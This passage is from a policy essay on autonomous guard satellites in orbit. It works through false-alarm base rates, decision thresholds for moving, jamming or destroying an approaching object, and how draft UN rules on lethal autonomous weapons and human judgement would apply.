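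A person could also make many of the judgments before the launch. Hundreds of rockets carry satellites into orbit every year, and their engines produce a bright plume like a missile's. Officers could give the system a list of expected launches and allow it to intercept only missiles from a particular region during a crisis. That would resemble the captain's decision to switch on a ship's automatic gun after checking the sky for civilian aircraft.

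### How often an alarm would be right

When attacks are rare, most of the alarms raised by even an accurate classifier can be false. For example, if 5 of every 10,000 approaches were hostile, software that detected 99 per cent of the hostile ones and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for every 5 correct ones.

The software will detect nearly all 5 hostile approaches, but it will also flag about 100 of the 9,995 harmless ones. Only 5 of the roughly 105 alarms, or about 5 per cent, will be right. The engineers could truthfully describe the software as 99 per cent accurate, but a controller would be badly mistaken to conclude that each alarm was 99 per cent likely to be right.

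| Illustrative case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hostile approaches in 10,000 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| The same, with a second independent check | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| 500 hostile approaches in 10,000 | 495 | 95 | 84% |

The second row applies if there is another check that is just as accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. It could be a different sensor or a call to the other satellite's operator. A controller looking at the same picture with the same label would help much less, because the mistakes would be related.

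The third row might describe a war in which an enemy was attacking satellites. The software has not improved, but an alarm is now more likely to signal a real attack. Somebody has to tell the system which situation it is in, or interpret its alarms accordingly, because a classifier tuned for war would be dangerous in a tense peace.

Better software could also raise the share of alarms that are right. For that share to reach 95 per cent in the peacetime case, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless approach in 38,000. Even if the software raised no false alarms in testing, engineers would need to test it on about 115,000 harmless approaches to be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was that low. They could simulate the approaches, but the result would depend on how closely the simulation matched real satellites' behaviour. Engineers also have too few real attacks to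 measure how many the software would miss.

### Moving, jamming or destroying

A 5 per cent chance of an attack is a good reason for a harmless response but a poor reason for a violent one. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *L* the loss if an attack succeeds, and *W* the harm done by acting against a harmless object. If the response would stop an attack, acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *L*).

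Suppose an unnecessary move is a thousandth as bad as losing the satellite, because it uses only a little fuel. Moving then makes sense if the chance of an attack is above 0.1 per cent. If mistaken jamming is a tenth as bad as losing the satellite, the chance must be above 9 per cent. If destroying an innocent satellite is ten times as bad as losing one's own, because of the debris and the risk of war, the chance must be above 91 per cent.

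On these figures, an ordinary peacetime alarm justifies moving but not jamming. An alarm confirmed by a second independent check justifies jamming as well. Neither justifies destroying the object. The calculation only tests whether an action is prudent, and the law may forbid an attack even if it looks worthwhile. The calculation also depends on values that software cannot find in its data, so somebody has to decide how much worse it is to destroy another country's satellite than to lose one's own.

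A satellite cannot always move out of the way. To miss an object by a kilometre, a satellite with 5,000 seconds of warning needs to change its speed by only about 0.2 metres per second. With 100 seconds, it needs a change of 10 metres per second, and many satellites' thrusters are too weak to achieve that in time. A weapon that steers towards its target can also follow the satellite. Early warning gives people time to think and makes it easier to move away, which is the harmless response.

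### Applying the three claims

**Moving away** involves no use of force, so neither the judgement claim nor the final-decision claim requires a person to approve it. The state is still responsible if a careless manoeuvre damages someone else's satellite. Engineers should also consider how the movement will look to others, because another country's guard satellite could mistake it for an attack. That risk calls for good rules and shared data, not for a person to approve each of tens of thousands of manoeuvres.

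**Jamming** falls in between. The state is accountable for any services its jamming interrupts, whether or not the jamming legally counts as force. If the jamming is an attack in an armed conflict, the judgement claim requires someone to have considered what the jammer could affect. An officer might know that only two foreign satellites will pass through a small zone in the next hour, and that neither provides navigation or emergency communications. The officer could then allow the guard satellite to jam either one for ten seconds if that foreign satellite changed course. This would meet the judgement claim but not the final-decision claim, which would require a person to approve each use.

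An instruction to jam any intruder at any time would not meet the judgement claim, because the officer would not know whose signals the satellite might block or why their satellites had come close.

**Destroying** another satellite requires the most judgement. Whether the object is a lawful target depends on its users, its purpose and the political situation, and the attacker must also consider debris. A general permission cannot settle these questions for an object nobody has identified yet. For satellites, the judgement claim therefore requires almost the same thing as the final-decision claim, but for a different reason. A person has to look at the individual object because that is the only way to get the necessary information.

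There are exceptions. In a war, analysts may have tracked an enemy's armed spacecraft since launch and established that it has no civilian use. A commander could decide in advance that the guard satellite may attack that one craft if it approaches. This decision would satisfy the judgement claim while the information stayed accurate, even if nobody approved the final shot.

A missile is an even easier case. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed limiting targets to military objectives by nature. That limit would allow autonomous defence against missiles, under further conditions, but would rule out autonomous attacks on satellites that are military only because of how people use them.

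The working group is less consistent about what people must do. At one point it recommends adjusting human control to the risk of each operation, and accepts that responsible development may be enough when the risk is low. Later it concludes that operators should always remain in the loop, and that a person should oversee every use of AI-driven satellites for targeting. The first approach is more workable, provided that destroying a satellite always counts as high risk. The group also suggests that a ban could cover autonomous attacks that stop critical satellites from working or create debris. This ban would sensibly include jamming that seriously affects essential services.

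The United States would probably accept much of this reasoning but not its vocabulary. According to the Lieber Institute, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Care in using a guard satellite would have to include finding out how often its alarms are false. An officer who knew that 95 per cent of them were false could hardly claim to have relied on them in good faith when destroying a satellite.

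### What paragraph 36 would add

The 2026 elements concern armed conflict, so in peacetime a state could use the measures in paragraph 36 only as a model. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS is more detailed on some points and helps show what the measures would involve in orbit.

| Measure | Moving away | Jamming | Destroying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human legal assessment | People approve the rules of movement before deployment | An officer assesses who may pass and which services could fail | An officer assesses the particular object, its users and the debris |
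| Limits on the task | A maximum distance and amount of fuel | A small zone, chosen frequencies, a short duration and one use before review | One identified object and a short period |
| Human authority over changes | Software may calculate a new path within the rules | Software may not widen the zone or jam for longer | Software may not choose a different target |
| A way to stop the system | Controllers can take over at the next contact | Permission expires automatically | Permission expires before the satellite loses contact |

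A limit on the number of uses, which the ICRC tried to restore to the elements, would be particularly helpful. In the peacetime example, a guard satellite that acted on every alarm would make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 approaches. If it had to wait for a new authorisation after each use, someone would have a chance to notice the first mistake before the satellite made another.

The rule on changing parameters needs care when software keeps learning. The December draft would have stopped a system from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning". According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair used "material" in his September revision because he thought words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous. Suppose a guard satellite keeps the same five-kilometre boundary but learns from recent visitors to treat a certain type of manoeuvre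 as hostile. This change should count as material because the satellite will now attack different objects.

The duty to have a way of stopping the system is hard to meet in low orbit, because a controller cannot switch off a satellite that is out of contact. The December draft offered alternatives, including self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms. A satellite that blew itself up would create debris, so deactivation is better. The simplest version would let the satellite use force only for a set period, say ten minutes, after a controller renewed its authorisation. After that, it could only move.

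### Self-protection under standing orders

Under Turkey's interpretation of paragraph 36(d), a satellite may protect itself without further approval if it stays within parameters that a human has authorised. After Turkey's delegate put this interpretation on record, the Chair asked whether anyone else wished to speak, and nobody did, according to the United Nations transcript. The other delegations' silence during a hurried final session is poor evidence that they agreed.

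The interpretation is reasonable for much of what a satellite does. An operator can authorise it to avoid debris, close its camera shutter when a laser hits it or change frequency when someone jams its signal. Nobody needs to approve each action. Turkey's delegate mentioned self-protection together with navigation, which suits defensive measures like these.

But the wording could also cover force. Suppose an officer authorises a satellite to destroy any object that comes within 20 kilometres and does not answer a radio call within a minute. The weather satellite comes too close and does not answer because its receiver uses another frequency, so the armed satellite destroys it. The software has stayed within parameters that a human authorised and has not changed its mission, so it has arguably complied with paragraph 36(d).

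The mistake was in the parameters, so the other measures would have to prevent it by requiring the officer to assess what might enter the zone and to limit the permission accordingly. Turkey's interpretation is therefore harmless if states apply paragraph 36 as a whole, as the ICRC wants. If they treat the measures as a list of options, as Canada does, a government could adopt the rule on parameters without the limits that make it useful.

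A guard satellite also raises the question, which Turkey did not address, of whether "self-protection" includes protecting another satellite. The term would not normally cover attacking something that threatens a companion. A government could argue that the two satellites form one system, but it would then be hard to explain why that system should not include every satellite the government owned.

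### Losing a satellite while waiting for approval

The main objection to human approval is that a state could lose its satellite because a controller is out of contact, hesitates or makes the wrong decision. The loss could be serious, since soldiers may depend on that satellite for communications and a government for warning of a nuclear attack.

In the peacetime example, however, a satellite that destroyed every object it classified as hostile would stop at most five attacks and destroy about 100 harmless objects. A human veto would prevent far more damage than it caused, even if it meant losing all five satellites. If the satellite were more valuable, a lower chance of attack would justify force, but the difference would not be enough. If losing it were as bad as destroying an innocent one, the chance of an attack would have to be above 50 per cent, and after an ordinary alarm it is 5 per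 cent.

The objection is much stronger in wartime, when most alarms may be right. An enemy could also jam the link to the ground before attacking, so that no approval could arrive. This would be an easy way to disarm a guard satellite that did nothing without approval, but a satellite free to fire whenever it lost contact could start a war because of a solar storm or a broken antenna.

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not begin choosing new targets when they lose communications. A guard satellite that followed the same rule could still defend itself after losing contact by moving, closing its shutters and perhaps jamming briefly within limits that an officer had set for the crisis. It could attack only missiles or particular spacecraft that people had already identified as lawful targets.

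This would leave some satellites vulnerable to an enemy spacecraft that nobody had identified. States can reduce the damage by spreading a service over many satellites and keeping spares, so that losing one is not a disaster. They can also prepare for an attack by many spacecraft at once, when controllers would have no time to examine each one. Analysts could study a suspicious group of spacecraft in the weeks beforehand, and a commander could authorise the guard satellites to act against that group if fighting began. The commander would have to give that permission before the enemy cut the link, and withdraw it if the crisis passed.
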